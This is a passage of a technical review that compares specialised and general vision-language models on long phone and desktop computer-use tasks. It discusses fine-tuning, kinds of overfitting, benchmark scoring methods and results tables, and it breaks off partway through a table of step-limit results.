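# Specialised and general vision-language models on long computer-use tasks: fine-tuning, overfitting and multi-agent designs

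## How computer-use models work and how they are scored

A computer-use model is an AI model that operates a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks. It receives a picture of the screen and responds with commands to click, swipe or type, which a small program carries out. Most such models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text that includes these commands. Because the model needs nothing from an app except its screen, it can work with software that has no programming interface.

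Developers build computer-use models in two ways. Some train one large VLM for many uses, including computer use. Others take a general VLM and train it further, mainly on recordings of app use. In *ColorBench*, a benchmark of long phone tasks, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote that the further-trained models do not necessarily beat the general ones, and that the extra training "can easily lead to overfitting". Whether they are right matters most for long-horizon tasks, which consist of many dependent steps, from about a dozen actions to several hundred, because short tasks leave less room for one kind of model to outperform the other. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, completed 83.5% of the mostly short desktop tasks in one standard benchmark but only 20.6% of the long ones in its successor, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026).

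### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user types, "Find the time of my dental appointment in my email and put it in my calendar." A program on the user's side sends the model this instruction with a screenshot of the home screen. The model writes a line of reasoning (the mail app is in the bottom row, so open it) and then a command, such as a click at 540 pixels across and 1,820 down. The program performs the click, captures the new screen, which shows the inbox, and sends it back. This loop repeats as the model searches for the dentist's message, opens it, finds "Thursday, 14:30", switches to the calendar, creates an event, types the details and presses Save. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action or the program reaches its step limit.

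Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, Google's *Computer Use* and OpenAI's *Computer use*, the companies' guides for programmers, all describe this loop. Claude gives coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot, while Google's model places each click on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, and the program converts the position to the real screen size. All three systems allow several actions in one turn, such as a click, some typing and a fresh screenshot, so a "step" in one study may include several actions that another study counts separately.

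*AgentProg* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally describes computer use as a loop. At each step *t*, the model chooses an action *a*ₜ based on the goal *g*, the current screen *o*ₜ and the history of earlier screens and actions, (*o*₀, *a*₀) to (*o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁). The history grows with every step, so most systems shorten it by keeping only the latest screens or summarising the old ones.

The calendar task draws on three abilities:

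- **Grounding** turns a description of a control ("the Save button") into its position on the screen. A small error here puts the click on Cancel.
- **Planning** breaks the task into subtasks, orders them and judges when the task is done. A model that plans badly may stop once it has found the email.
- **Memory** keeps what an earlier screen showed and a later step needs. When the calendar is open the email is out of sight, and 14:30 survives only in the history.

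Some of these faults are easier to notice than others. A missed click usually shows on the next screenshot, and the model can try again. An appointment wrongly saved for 16:30 looks normal, so nothing on the screen prompts a correction. Planning errors can be just as hard to notice. Tian and colleagues saw one phone agent finish two of the three items on a to-do list and declare the job complete. The loop itself also has weak points. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without checking the result. And because the model acts on a still picture, its click will miss a pop-up that moves while the model is reasoning. *OSWORLD 2.0* documents this failure in a travel-booking task.

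### General models, specialised models and frameworks

*OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks first released in 2024, defines the terms that most comparisons now use. A *general model* has broad abilities, such as conversation and coding, and can use a computer when prompted. A *specialised model* has been trained specifically as a computer-use agent, and its developers' reports cover little else. An *agentic framework* is a program that organises one or more models into a structured workflow, commonly with a GPT-family model for planning and a specialised model for grounding.

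Song and colleagues define specialised models more narrowly, as general VLMs fine-tuned on extensive GUI data, which better suits a question about fine-tuning. Specialised and general models differ in the amount of GUI training and the emphasis placed on it. Song and colleagues note that all the open-source models they tested, including the general ones, had some training on phone interfaces, to varying degrees.

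A framework can call either a specialised or a general model, and its score belongs to the whole system, which is easy to miss in a results table. Song and colleagues found the commercial models poor at locating controls, so they paired each with a small open model that turned its descriptions into click positions. Those entries are frameworks under OSWorld's definitions. In some frameworks, a model controls when to move to the next subtask, while in others ordinary code controls this and determines whether a step counts as done, an approach called enforced execution.

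### Two ways of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a narrower body of data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does it by example. In the procedure that the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) sets out for a phone-operating model, each training example is one step of a recording: the instruction *x*, the recent history *h*ₜ, the screen *o*ₜ and the response *y*ₜ that the model should have given, reasoning and action together. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

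L = − Σₖ log p(*y*ₜ,ₖ | *y*ₜ,<ₖ, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *x*),

where *y*ₜ,ₖ is the *k*-th token (word fragment) of that response. If the recording shows a click on the calendar's plus sign and the model gave that click a low probability, the loss is high, and training pushes the probability up.

The formula does not measure whether the appointment ends up in the calendar. Developers partly make up for this by filtering the recordings. *UI-Mate* (2026), which presents another GUI model, keeps only those in which a check confirmed every required outcome. But successful recordings mostly show the screens that a successful run passes through. After one wrong click, the model faces a screen that no recording covers, its next action is less reliable, and it drifts further from its training data. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) treats this drift as a central weakness of SFT and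 adds recordings that start from such screens.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and receives a reward for good results. UI-Mate goes through RL after SFT, with a reward for finishing the task and none for imitating a recorded action. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. *CGL* (2026), a study of GUI models that keep learning new apps, gives an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, with a reward of 1 for the success and 0 for each failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes the successful actions more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so CGL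 falls back on SFT with a recorded demonstration. This kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which is a good reason to do SFT first.

### Three things called overfitting

In statistics, overfitting means that a model fits its training data so closely that it performs worse on new data. Writers on GUI models use the word for at least three different faults, each of which requires a different measurement to detect.

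One is **poor transfer**, where the model improves in the apps or on the kinds of task it trained on, but not on others. Testers check for it by scoring the model before and after fine-tuning, both on familiar apps and on apps absent from the training data. The "before" score is essential because a specialised model that fails in a new app may have started from a general model that failed there just as often, in which case fine-tuning did no harm.

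Testing on held-out tasks from the same dataset also does not show how a model would perform in other software. *GUI-360°* (2025) used 80% of its dataset for training and the other 20% for testing. After SFT, two models located controls with over 82% accuracy, a real gain on screens of the same kind. Averages can also mislead. *MedUIGym* (2026), a test of GUI agents on clinical software, reports results separately for tasks inside and outside the training distribution. SFT raised one small model's average score on the inside tasks from 6.8 to 13.7, but the model's success rate fell on two of the sources that make up that average. Transfer to longer tasks needs a separate test. Tian and colleagues built one by adding 19 tasks to an existing phone benchmark, some of which chain as many as 10 or 20 subtasks.

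Fine-tuning can also cause **forgetting**, the loss of abilities that the model had before. Tests for forgetting have to cover tasks other than computer use. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which fine-tuned a text model on technical reports, tested it on 14,042 general-knowledge questions before and after training, on the grounds that the amount of forgetting can't be predicted from the training method alone.

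Training a VLM to produce actions can severely reduce its general abilities. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), a VLM trained only on recordings of robot movements fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a picture. A score that far below guessing suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not necessarily that it could no longer recognise objects. *ZeroVLN* (2026) separates the two by supplying the word "Answer:" and checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so that the output format can't affect the score. Two navigation models with heavily altered VLMs still scored close to chance, against 62.86% for the unaltered VLM that *ZeroVLN* uses as its base, which indicates that they had lost much of the ability itself. These results show that action training can erase general abilities, but robot control and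 navigation differ considerably from operating phone apps, and the results don't show that GUI training usually has this effect.

The third is **tuning to a benchmark**. A developer may train on data that closely resembles the test, or try many settings and keep the one that scores best on it. Song and colleagues fine-tuned two models on ColorBench's own training set and rightly list them separately, since the other models lacked that preparation. Testing a model on new tasks of equal difficulty in the same apps can expose benchmark tuning. If the score drops on those tasks, the model had adapted to the particular test, but if it drops only in other apps, the problem is poor transfer to new apps.

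Forgetting and poor transfer can occur separately. A model might lose most of its general knowledge and still cope with unfamiliar apps. But forgetting may also cause poor transfer to long tasks, if those tasks draw on general planning ability and fine-tuning erodes it. ColorBench's overfitting claim is about poor transfer, and a benchmark of phone tasks alone cannot establish its cause.

### What a score counts

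The easiest way to score a model is **offline**, against a recorded path. The tester shows the model each screenshot from the recording and checks whether its proposed action matches the recorded one. This is quick and repeatable, but it has two defects that get worse as tasks get longer. A model that opens the calendar through the search bar, where the recording used the icon, is marked wrong even though its route works. The next screenshot also comes from the recording regardless of what the model did, so the test doesn't measure how well the model handles its own mistakes.

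**Live scoring** lets the model act in a real or virtual machine and then checks the result. Each OSWorld task comes with one script that sets up the machine and another that checks its final state, for example whether a file holds the right values. The research organisation Epoch AI explains in its review of the benchmark that any route to the target state counts, even one that hardly uses the interface. It found that about 15% of the tasks need only a text terminal and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. It also judged about 10% of the tasks seriously faulty. In one, the user asks to zoom out a little, but the script accepts any reduction, however large. The maintainers also keep editing the tasks, so a higher score in a later year need not mean a better model. Advertisements, slow pages and the risk of an unintended payment further complicate live testing on real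 phones.

ColorBench takes a middle approach, **graph-based simulation**. Its builders collected screenshots from real phones and linked them in a graph, where each node is a screen state and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. The graph holds 1,989 screenshots and supports 175 tasks in 21 apps. A model can take any of several correct routes, or make a mistake and recover, and every tester uses the same simulated phone. However, the graph contains only what its builders included, on average 1.9 onward actions per node apart from universal ones such as "back", so a valid route that nobody foresaw can go unrecognised. Song and colleagues checked the graph against physical phones, but their published comparison covers only ten tasks, all of which failed in both settings, sometimes for different reasons. It does not show how often the phone and the graph agree on a success.

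Most results are summarised by a success rate (SR), the share of tasks finished completely, and a completion rate (CR), which measures partial progress. The definition of CR varies by benchmark. In ColorBench, it is the share of subtasks completed, each marked by a milestone in the graph. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page defines two similar measures for that benchmark. Binary accuracy requires every checkpoint of a task to pass, while partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints satisfied. The OSWorld 2.0 script checks only the final state of each task, against about 27 weighted checkpoints.

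SR and CR can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a benchmark has four tasks with four milestones each. A model that reaches three milestones in every task has a CR of 75% and an SR of zero, while a model that finishes two tasks and reaches no milestones in the others scores 50% on both. The second model is more useful to someone who needs tasks finished, though the first may be closer to completing all four. Benchmark designers decide how finely to divide each task, so CR figures from different benchmarks are not comparable.

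### The arithmetic of long tasks

A small difference in reliability per step becomes a large one over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and no error is ever put right, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, 13 steps succeed 0.95¹³ of the time, about 51%. Thirteen is roughly the average length of the shortest correct route in ColorBench. In OSWorld 2.0 the model Claude Opus 4.7 made 318 tool calls per task on average, and over 318 steps even 99.5% reliability gives only about 20%. (The two lengths are not quite alike, since the 318 includes the model's detours.)

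If the model notices and repairs half of its errors, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and it completes a 13-step task about 72% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 13 steps, no repair | 13 steps, half of errors repaired | 318 steps, no repair | 318 steps, half of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | 72% | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 88% | 94% | 4% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 94% | 97% | 20% | 45% |

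*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level *s*. The limit is ln *s* / ln *p* steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. For even odds of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 27 at 97.5%, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the manageable length. Fine-tuning that improves clicking accuracy by two percentage points could therefore raise success on long tasks considerably, while fine-tuning that makes a model slightly less likely to check its work could lower it by as much.

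The rule assumes that steps are independent, which is wrong in several ways. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a simple task with the whole plan supplied: looking up numbers in a list and adding them up, one per turn. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them got fewer than half of its runs right. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering. The test used only text, but a wrong click on a screen would also make later errors more likely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how errors also become harder to repair late in a task, because more depends on what came before and some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. The assumption that half of all errors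 get repaired is probably generous, since the agents in OSWorld 2.0 used less than 7% of their budget on recovery and repair.

Other departures from independence make *p*ⁿ too low, because errors cluster in hard tasks. If an agent always succeeds at half of all 13-step tasks and has 90% reliability per step on the other half, its average reliability per step is still 95%, but its overall success rate is about 63% instead of 51%. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that for every model the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds, so assuming a constant rate underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Hamilton used task data from the evaluator METR, not GUI tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough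 to produce this pattern, even if no single run becomes safer as it goes along, because the runs that last are mostly the easy ones.

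## Released models compared on long phone tasks

In October 2025, Song and colleagues ran both specialised and general models, ten open and three closed, on ColorBench, a set of 175 phone tasks. Of these tasks, 74 use one app and 101 use several. The apps and instructions are Chinese. In one task, the model must find the price of a particular set meal for two on Meituan, Dazhong Dianping and TikTok, and then send the cheapest offer to a friend. It has to remember the three prices and what it is comparing as it moves between apps.

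Song and colleagues concluded that specialised models do not necessarily beat general ones. They attributed this to overfitting, citing the low scores of two specialised families, UI-TARS and OS-Atlas-Pro, at the 7B size (seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts). The conclusion and the explanation need separate checks, because the table supports the conclusion much better than the explanation.

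### The ColorBench table

Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a general model from Alibaba. The table includes at least one specialised counterpart for each size.

| Size | Model | Kind | SR, one app | SR, several apps | SR, all tasks | CR, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | general | 23.0% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 33.5% |
| 7B | GUI-Owl | specialised | 25.7% | 16.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |
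| 7B | OS-Atlas-Pro | specialised | 10.8% | 4.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% |
| 7B | UI-TARS-1.5 | specialised | 9.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 15.2% |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-VL | general | 24.3% | 11.9% | 17.1% | 32.5% |
| 32B | GUI-Owl | specialised | 36.5% | 22.8% | 28.6% | 42.8% |
| 72B | Qwen2.5-VL | general | 21.6% | 16.8% | 18.9% | 33.2% |
| 72B | UI-TARS | specialised | 33.8% | 23.8% | 28.0% | 46.0% |

An older 7B version of UI-TARS also scored 4.0%. Including it, the specialised model wins three of the six same-size comparisons, and all three losses are at 7B. GUI-Owl's win at 7B, by 36 tasks to 27, could easily be luck, but the other gaps are 15 to 20 tasks and would rarely occur by chance. Qwen3-VL-235B, a general model, scored highest among models without extra training or helper modules, at 30.9%, but it is several times larger than any model in the table above.

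"Not necessarily better" is a fair reading, but it is equally fair to say that at 32B and 72B the specialised model finished about 50% more tasks than the general one.

### Why the table does not establish overfitting

The ColorBench table gives only one result each for UI-TARS and OS-Atlas-Pro, on one collection of apps. Testing whether the fine-tuned models transfer poorly would require scores from before and after fine-tuning, on both familiar and new apps.

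The table also doesn't include the parent of every specialised model. Ye, Zhang and colleagues built GUI-Owl on Qwen2.5-VL (*Mobile-Agent-v3*, 2025), which is in the table, and GUI-Owl scored higher than its parent at both sizes. But OS-Atlas-Pro-7B and the original UI-TARS started from the older Qwen2-VL, which Song and colleagues did not test, so the table can't show whether fine-tuning helped or harmed them. For example, fine-tuning doubled OS-Atlas-Pro's score if Qwen2-VL would have finished 3% of the tasks, but greatly reduced it if Qwen2-VL would have finished 15%.

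The models also differ in what they know about Chinese apps. A model trained on few recordings of Meituan may fail in that app without having lost any earlier ability. Song and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's weak result (15.4%, even with a helper to place its clicks) to a lack of knowledge about operating phones, and they report that GUI-Owl improved after further training on their own Chinese data. Both observations support more app training, which is in tension with the warning that such training easily backfires.

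The testers ran each open model with its developers' published prompt and its own names for actions, then converted its output into ColorBench's nine actions. This suits specialised models better than one shared prompt would, because they expect the format they were trained on. But any errors in the conversion count against the model. The GUI-Owl family may also have had an advantage, because GUI-Owl-32B drew the graph's clickable regions, which determine whether a click counts as a hit. Human experts checked the regions, so the effect is probably slight.

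The table also fits badly with overfitting as a general rule. UI-TARS rises from 4.0% at 7B to 28.0% at 72B, while Qwen2.5-VL rises only from 15.4% to 18.9%. If training on GUI data usually ruined a model for long tasks, the 72B UI-TARS should have done badly too. Small models may have less spare capacity and so lose more when fine-tuned, or the 7B versions may have failed for a simpler reason, such as badly formed output.

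If fine-tuning made models better at short tasks but worse at long ones, a specialised model's lead should shrink when tasks involve more than one app. The lead does shrink at 72B, from 12 percentage points to 7, but it hardly changes at 32B (12 to 11), and at 7B GUI-Owl's lead grows from 3 points to 7.

### MobiFlow puts the small specialised models ahead

*MobiFlow* (2026) covers 240 tasks in 20 widely used phone apps and ranks the same model families in nearly the reverse order. Like ColorBench, it runs on a graph of recorded screens, but each task has its own graph, made by merging several successful recordings. For example, posting a comment on the social network Weibo takes about 15 steps, and seven recordings were enough to cover the valid routes. Of the 240 tasks, 160 are ordinary and 80 belong to four special scenarios: instructions that spell out the steps, instructions with typing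 errors and emoji, interruptions such as pop-ups, and "open exploration", where the graph includes wrong turns that the model has to recover from.

| Model | Kind | Ordinary tasks, SR | Detailed instructions, SR | Noisy wording, CR | Interruptions, CR | Open exploration, CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 (8B) | specialised | 60.4% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 74.5% | 65.7% |
| GUI-Owl (8B) | specialised | 55.7% | 41.6% | 64.7% | 67.4% | 67.1% |
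| MobiMind (4B) | specialised | 53.8% | 42.3% | 55.1% | 58.3% | 58.6% |
| AutoGLM-Phone (9B) | specialised | 16.7% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5 | general | 49.7% | 59.3% | 71.1% | 46.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | general | 43.6% | 58.3% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 57.9% |

On ordinary tasks, three small specialised models beat every general model in the test, and UI-TARS-1.5 took under 2 seconds per action while GPT-5 took 55. GPT-5 led on tasks with detailed instructions, noisy wording or open exploration. *MobiFlow* takes this as a sign that general models generalise better, and the pattern is what one would expect if fine-tuning produced a narrow skill.

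The evidence for that reading is thin, though. Eighty tasks over four scenarios make about 20 each, if the split is even, so GPT-5's three-point lead in open exploration is worth less than one task. The scenarios also use different tasks, so differences between their scores do not isolate the effect of the disturbance. GPT-5's completion rate rises from 62.7% on ordinary tasks to 71.1% on noisy ones, and typing errors surely did not cause that improvement. *MobiFlow* also compares more directly how well models follow instructions with and without noise. UI-TARS-1.5 scored the same both times, GPT-5 and GUI-Owl each lost less than a point, and only MobiMind lost much, nearly five points. In these results, sensitivity to odd wording looks like a weakness of MobiMind rather than of specialised models in general.

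When testers in the same study repeated tasks several times, UI-TARS-1.5 and MobiMind took much the same route each time and got stable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a wider range of routes, and their completion rates differed greatly between runs. Fine-tuning may explain this difference. Consistency is valuable in a product unless an app requires a route the model never learned.

*MobiFlow* gave the general models OmniParser, a separate screen parser that draws numbered boxes around the clickable elements, so that the model selects a number instead of working out a position. This removes the task that general models tend to do worst, but it makes them depend on the parser's boxes. The specialised models ran in their developers' own frameworks, and GUI-Owl's framework calls the model several times for each action. It is hard to tell whether these arrangements favour one side overall,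 but they mean that the 11-point gap between UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-5 measures each model together with its supporting software.

### The clash over UI-TARS

UI-TARS-1.5 finished 4.0% of the tasks in ColorBench and 60.4% in MobiFlow. This is probably the same model, although ColorBench lists it as 7B and MobiFlow as 8B. GUI-Owl's label differs in the same way, which suggests two ways of counting parameters.

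ColorBench's harder tasks explain some of the difference. The MobiFlow results leave out tasks that cross between apps, which make up more than half of ColorBench. But UI-TARS-1.5 scored only 9.5% even on ColorBench's single-app tasks. Harder tasks should also lower every model's score by a roughly similar factor, yet GUI-Owl's score is less than three times as high in MobiFlow as in ColorBench, while UI-TARS's is fifteen times as high. Something in one of the two set-ups affected UI-TARS in particular.

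One possible explanation is that the two benchmarks handle mistakes differently. MobiFlow's ordinary graphs contain only correct routes. After a wrong action, the screen stays as it was, goes blank or shows a prompt, and a model that clicked the wrong button may get another try from the same place, within a limit of 50 steps. In ColorBench, a wrong click can lead to a wrong page, which the model must recognise and leave. A model that learned from successful recordings and rarely saw such pages would do well on MobiFlow and badly on ColorBench. This would be a real fault of fine-tuning and would matter on an actual phone, but GUI-Owl is also fine-tuned and its performance did not collapse.

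The other possible explanation is the conversion of outputs. MobiFlow ran UI-TARS inside its official framework, whereas ColorBench used the official prompt but had the testers translate the model's actions. A translation error could badly lower one model family's scores without affecting the others, although it would also have to leave the 72B version unaffected, since that version did well. Running the MobiFlow version of UI-TARS on ColorBench's tasks would settle the matter. Until someone does, ColorBench's most striking example of overfitting might be partly an artefact of the test.

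### MobileWorld at the end of 2025

In *MobileWorld*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model on a working, emulated Android phone rather than a recorded graph. Their benchmark has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and 62% of the tasks involve more than one app. To make the results checkable, they replaced commercial services with open-source equivalents, such as Mattermost for Slack, and checked the apps' databases for the expected message or order. GPT-5 took about 28 steps per task on average, twice as many as on AndroidWorld, an older phone benchmark on which the best systems had scored above 90%.

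Of the 201 tasks, 116 need only the GUI. The others require the model to ask the user a question or call an outside tool, which several specialised models cannot do. The overall score seems to count those tasks as failures for these models. GUI-Owl-7B scores 7.7% on GUI-only tasks and 4.5% overall, which is almost exactly what it would score if it failed all the other tasks. The GUI-only results are therefore a fairer comparison of how well the models operate apps.

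On those tasks the closed general models scored between 47.8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 55.6% (Gemini 3 Pro). The best specialised model, a closed version of ByteDance's UI-TARS, scored 26.3%. Kong and colleagues describe this as a gap between agentic frameworks and specialised models, because each closed general model used a small grounding model, UI-Ins-7B, to place its clicks. They attribute the gap to the specialised models' weaker reasoning, poorer coordination across apps, and lack of support for asking questions and using tools. The lack of support cannot explain the gap on tasks that need only the GUI.

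However, a general model also scored poorly. Qwen3-VL ran alone, without a grounding model, and its largest version got 12.8%. That was less than half the score of ByteDance's UI-TARS and below two other specialised models, UI-Venus-72B (16.4%) and the much smaller GELab-Zero-4B (16.1%). In December 2025, the main gap was between the leading closed models and all the others. GUI-Owl had beaten an older general model on ColorBench, but here its 32B version scored 8.5%, below Qwen3-VL-32B's 11.9%. This reversal is weak evidence, because the difference is only about four tasks and Qwen3-VL is newer than the general model in ColorBench.

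General models were improving at long phone tasks without becoming specialised. The closed models had earlier used a borrowed grounding model, which could have contributed to their results. *MobileWorld Update*, from Tongyi-MAI, the Alibaba team behind the benchmark, explains that many leading models had since gained grounding abilities of their own, so the team tested them alone. It reports that ByteDance's general model Seed-2.0-Pro reached 62.7%, more than the best framework. In later comparisons, the team found that Claude Opus 4.7 beat version 4.6 by 15.5 points, mostly because it had become better at breaking out of loops of repeated actions.

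### The ordering in mid-2026

In July 2026 the same Alibaba group published the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, and a specialised model moved to the top of MobileWorld. The table lists its GUI-only results, on 117 tasks, alongside selected results from December.

| Reported | Model | Kind | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | general, in a framework | 55.6% |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5 with UI-Ins-7B | general, in a framework | 54.0% |
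| Dec 2025 | Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | specialised | 26.3% |
| Dec 2025 | Qwen3-VL-235B | general | 12.8% |
| July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent 27B | specialised | 82.1% |
| July 2026 | Seed 2.1 Pro | general | 73.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | general | 70.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | general | 67.5% |
| July 2026 | Qwen-UI-Agent 35B-A3B | specialised | 65.0% |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 58.1% |
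| July 2026 | GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | specialised | 43.9% |
| July 2026 | MAI-UI-235B | specialised | 39.7% |
| July 2026 | UI-Venus-1.5-30B | specialised | 17.1% |

One specialised model leads, the large general models follow, and the older specialised models come last. Scores among specialised models range from 17% to 82%, a much wider spread than the gap between the best specialised model and the best general one. Size does not explain this spread, since MAI-UI, the same group's previous model, has nearly nine times as many parameters as the winner but scored less than half as much. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the new model was trained with SFT and then RL on runs of more than 100 steps, using some 10,000 simultaneous simulated environments and over 100 physical phones. Its developers also tried to preserve the general abilities of the model they started from. This process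 is very different from training on short recordings, so any warning about fine-tuning should specify the kind of training involved.

Qwen-UI-Agent's lead over Seed 2.1 Pro is about ten tasks, which could still be due to chance, and Alibaba built both the winning model and the benchmark. Alibaba's second test, MobileWorld-Real, has 409 tasks on real phones with live accounts, all of which the developers say they kept out of training. Qwen-UI-Agent finished 92.2% of them and Seed 2.1 Pro 88.7%. A panel of five AI judges decided whether each task was finished, and it agreed with human experts on 92.8% of the 666 runs checked. The 3.5-point lead is smaller than the judges' error rate. Qwen-UI-Agent clearly did better than GUI-Owl-1.5 and UI-Venus-1.5, which finished about a third of the tasks.

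Specialised models tend to do best on their developers' own benchmarks. The clearest case is GELab-Zero-4B, from the Chinese company StepFun. In Alibaba's tests, it scored 73.4% on StepFun's AndroidDaily benchmark, ahead of the very large general model Kimi K2.6 (67.6%). On MobileWorld-Real, it scored 31.3%, the lowest in the table, while Kimi K2.6 scored 62.6%. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, puts vivo's specialised model 5.1 points above the best closed model on vivo's own benchmark, but claims only that it is competitive with closed models on AndroidWorld. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), the 27B model comes first on the developers' own VenusBench-Mobile, with 48.7%. On MobileWorld, it trails the strongest specialised agent but beats the general models selected for that comparison.

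Such results could come from tuning to the benchmark, or from legitimately training on the apps that a company's customers use and then testing on those apps. Only new tasks in the same apps could distinguish between these explanations. Until then, a specialised model's score on an outside benchmark deserves more weight than its score on its developer's own. The way testers run the general models can also bias a comparison. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did the planning but relied on UI-Venus-72B, a specialised model, to place their clicks.

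Scores from different reports are hard to combine even when the benchmark has the same name. In May, Sui, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported in *AndroidDaily* that the strongest model finished 62.0% of their 350 tasks in commercial apps. Two months later, Alibaba reported 97.5% for Qwen-UI-Agent and over 90% for four general models on AndroidDaily. Alibaba may have used an earlier edition, which had 235 tasks. Sui and colleagues also point out a problem with slow models, which tended to be more accurate. On a live phone, the screen can change while a model is still reasoning, and then its click lands in the wrong place. Graph benchmarks miss this problem because they use recorded screens, which don't change while the model reasons.

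Even the July table doesn't show how much of the winner's success came from fine-tuning, because it has no score for the 27B model from which Qwen-UI-Agent started. The second Qwen-UI-Agent in the table suggests that the choice of base model can matter a lot. The developers trained it with the same pipeline on a base that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and it scored 17 points lower than the 27B version, behind three of the general models. ColorBench's table compares OS-Atlas-Pro and the original UI-TARS with a newer model than their own base, which could explain part of the deficit at 7B.

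## Released models compared on desktop tasks

Scores for desktop tasks go back further than scores for phone tasks. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong has recorded models' scores on one set of desktop tasks since July 2025, and the top score has switched between general and specialised models more than once.

### OSWorld-Verified, July 2025 to August 2026

In July 2025 XLANG Lab re-released its OSWorld benchmark as OSWorld-Verified. According to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people had spent two months repairing some 300 faults, including tasks that broke when a website changed and scripts that rejected correct answers. The lab then reran the leading models. To get a later model on the official *OSWorld* leaderboard, developers must let the lab run it or, if the lab trusts them, submit the records of their own runs.

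Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results up to 7 August 2026. The table compares one specialised model with one general model at each date. All the models had a limit of 100 steps, except possibly Qwen-CUA, whose score comes from its developers' own paper, *Qwen-CUA* (2026).

| Date | Specialised model | SR | General model | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.4% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% |
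| July 2025 | OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% |
| August 2026 | Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

In the first row, UI-TARS, a small specialised model, finished five times as many tasks as a general model ten times its size. The same UI-TARS model came far behind Qwen2.5-VL on ColorBench's phone tasks. Its desktop result makes it less likely that fine-tuning ruined its ability to do multi-step work in general, and more likely that unfamiliar apps or the test's set-up held it back on the phone. XLANG Lab credited the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA mainly to large collections of recorded human computer use.

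Claude Sonnet 4 was already ahead of every specialised model that July, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led by about ten points in October. Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model from the start-up H Company, then overtook the general models, including Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Its seven-point lead is probably real, but smaller gaps on this leaderboard are little evidence of a real difference. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) reports 78.85% for a 122-billion-parameter version, which is below the smaller version's official average, and the smaller version's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

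General models caught up over the summer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7% in July, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August. Qwen-CUA's lead over Claude Fable 5 amounts to less than one task, though the larger Qwen-CUA-Max, with over a trillion parameters, scored 87.6%. XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, also co-wrote the Qwen-CUA paper.

The best score by a single model doubled in thirteen months, from about 44% to 88%. The gap between the best specialised model and the best general model was under ten points on every date in the table. A model's release date predicts its score better than whether it is specialised or general.

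### What extra steps bring

The official results list several models more than once, with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. A higher limit helps only if a model keeps making progress instead of stopping early or repeating itself, so the gain in score is a rough sign of how well the model sustains that progress over many steps.

| Model | Kind | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Gain, 15 to 100 (points) |
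|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 20.0 |
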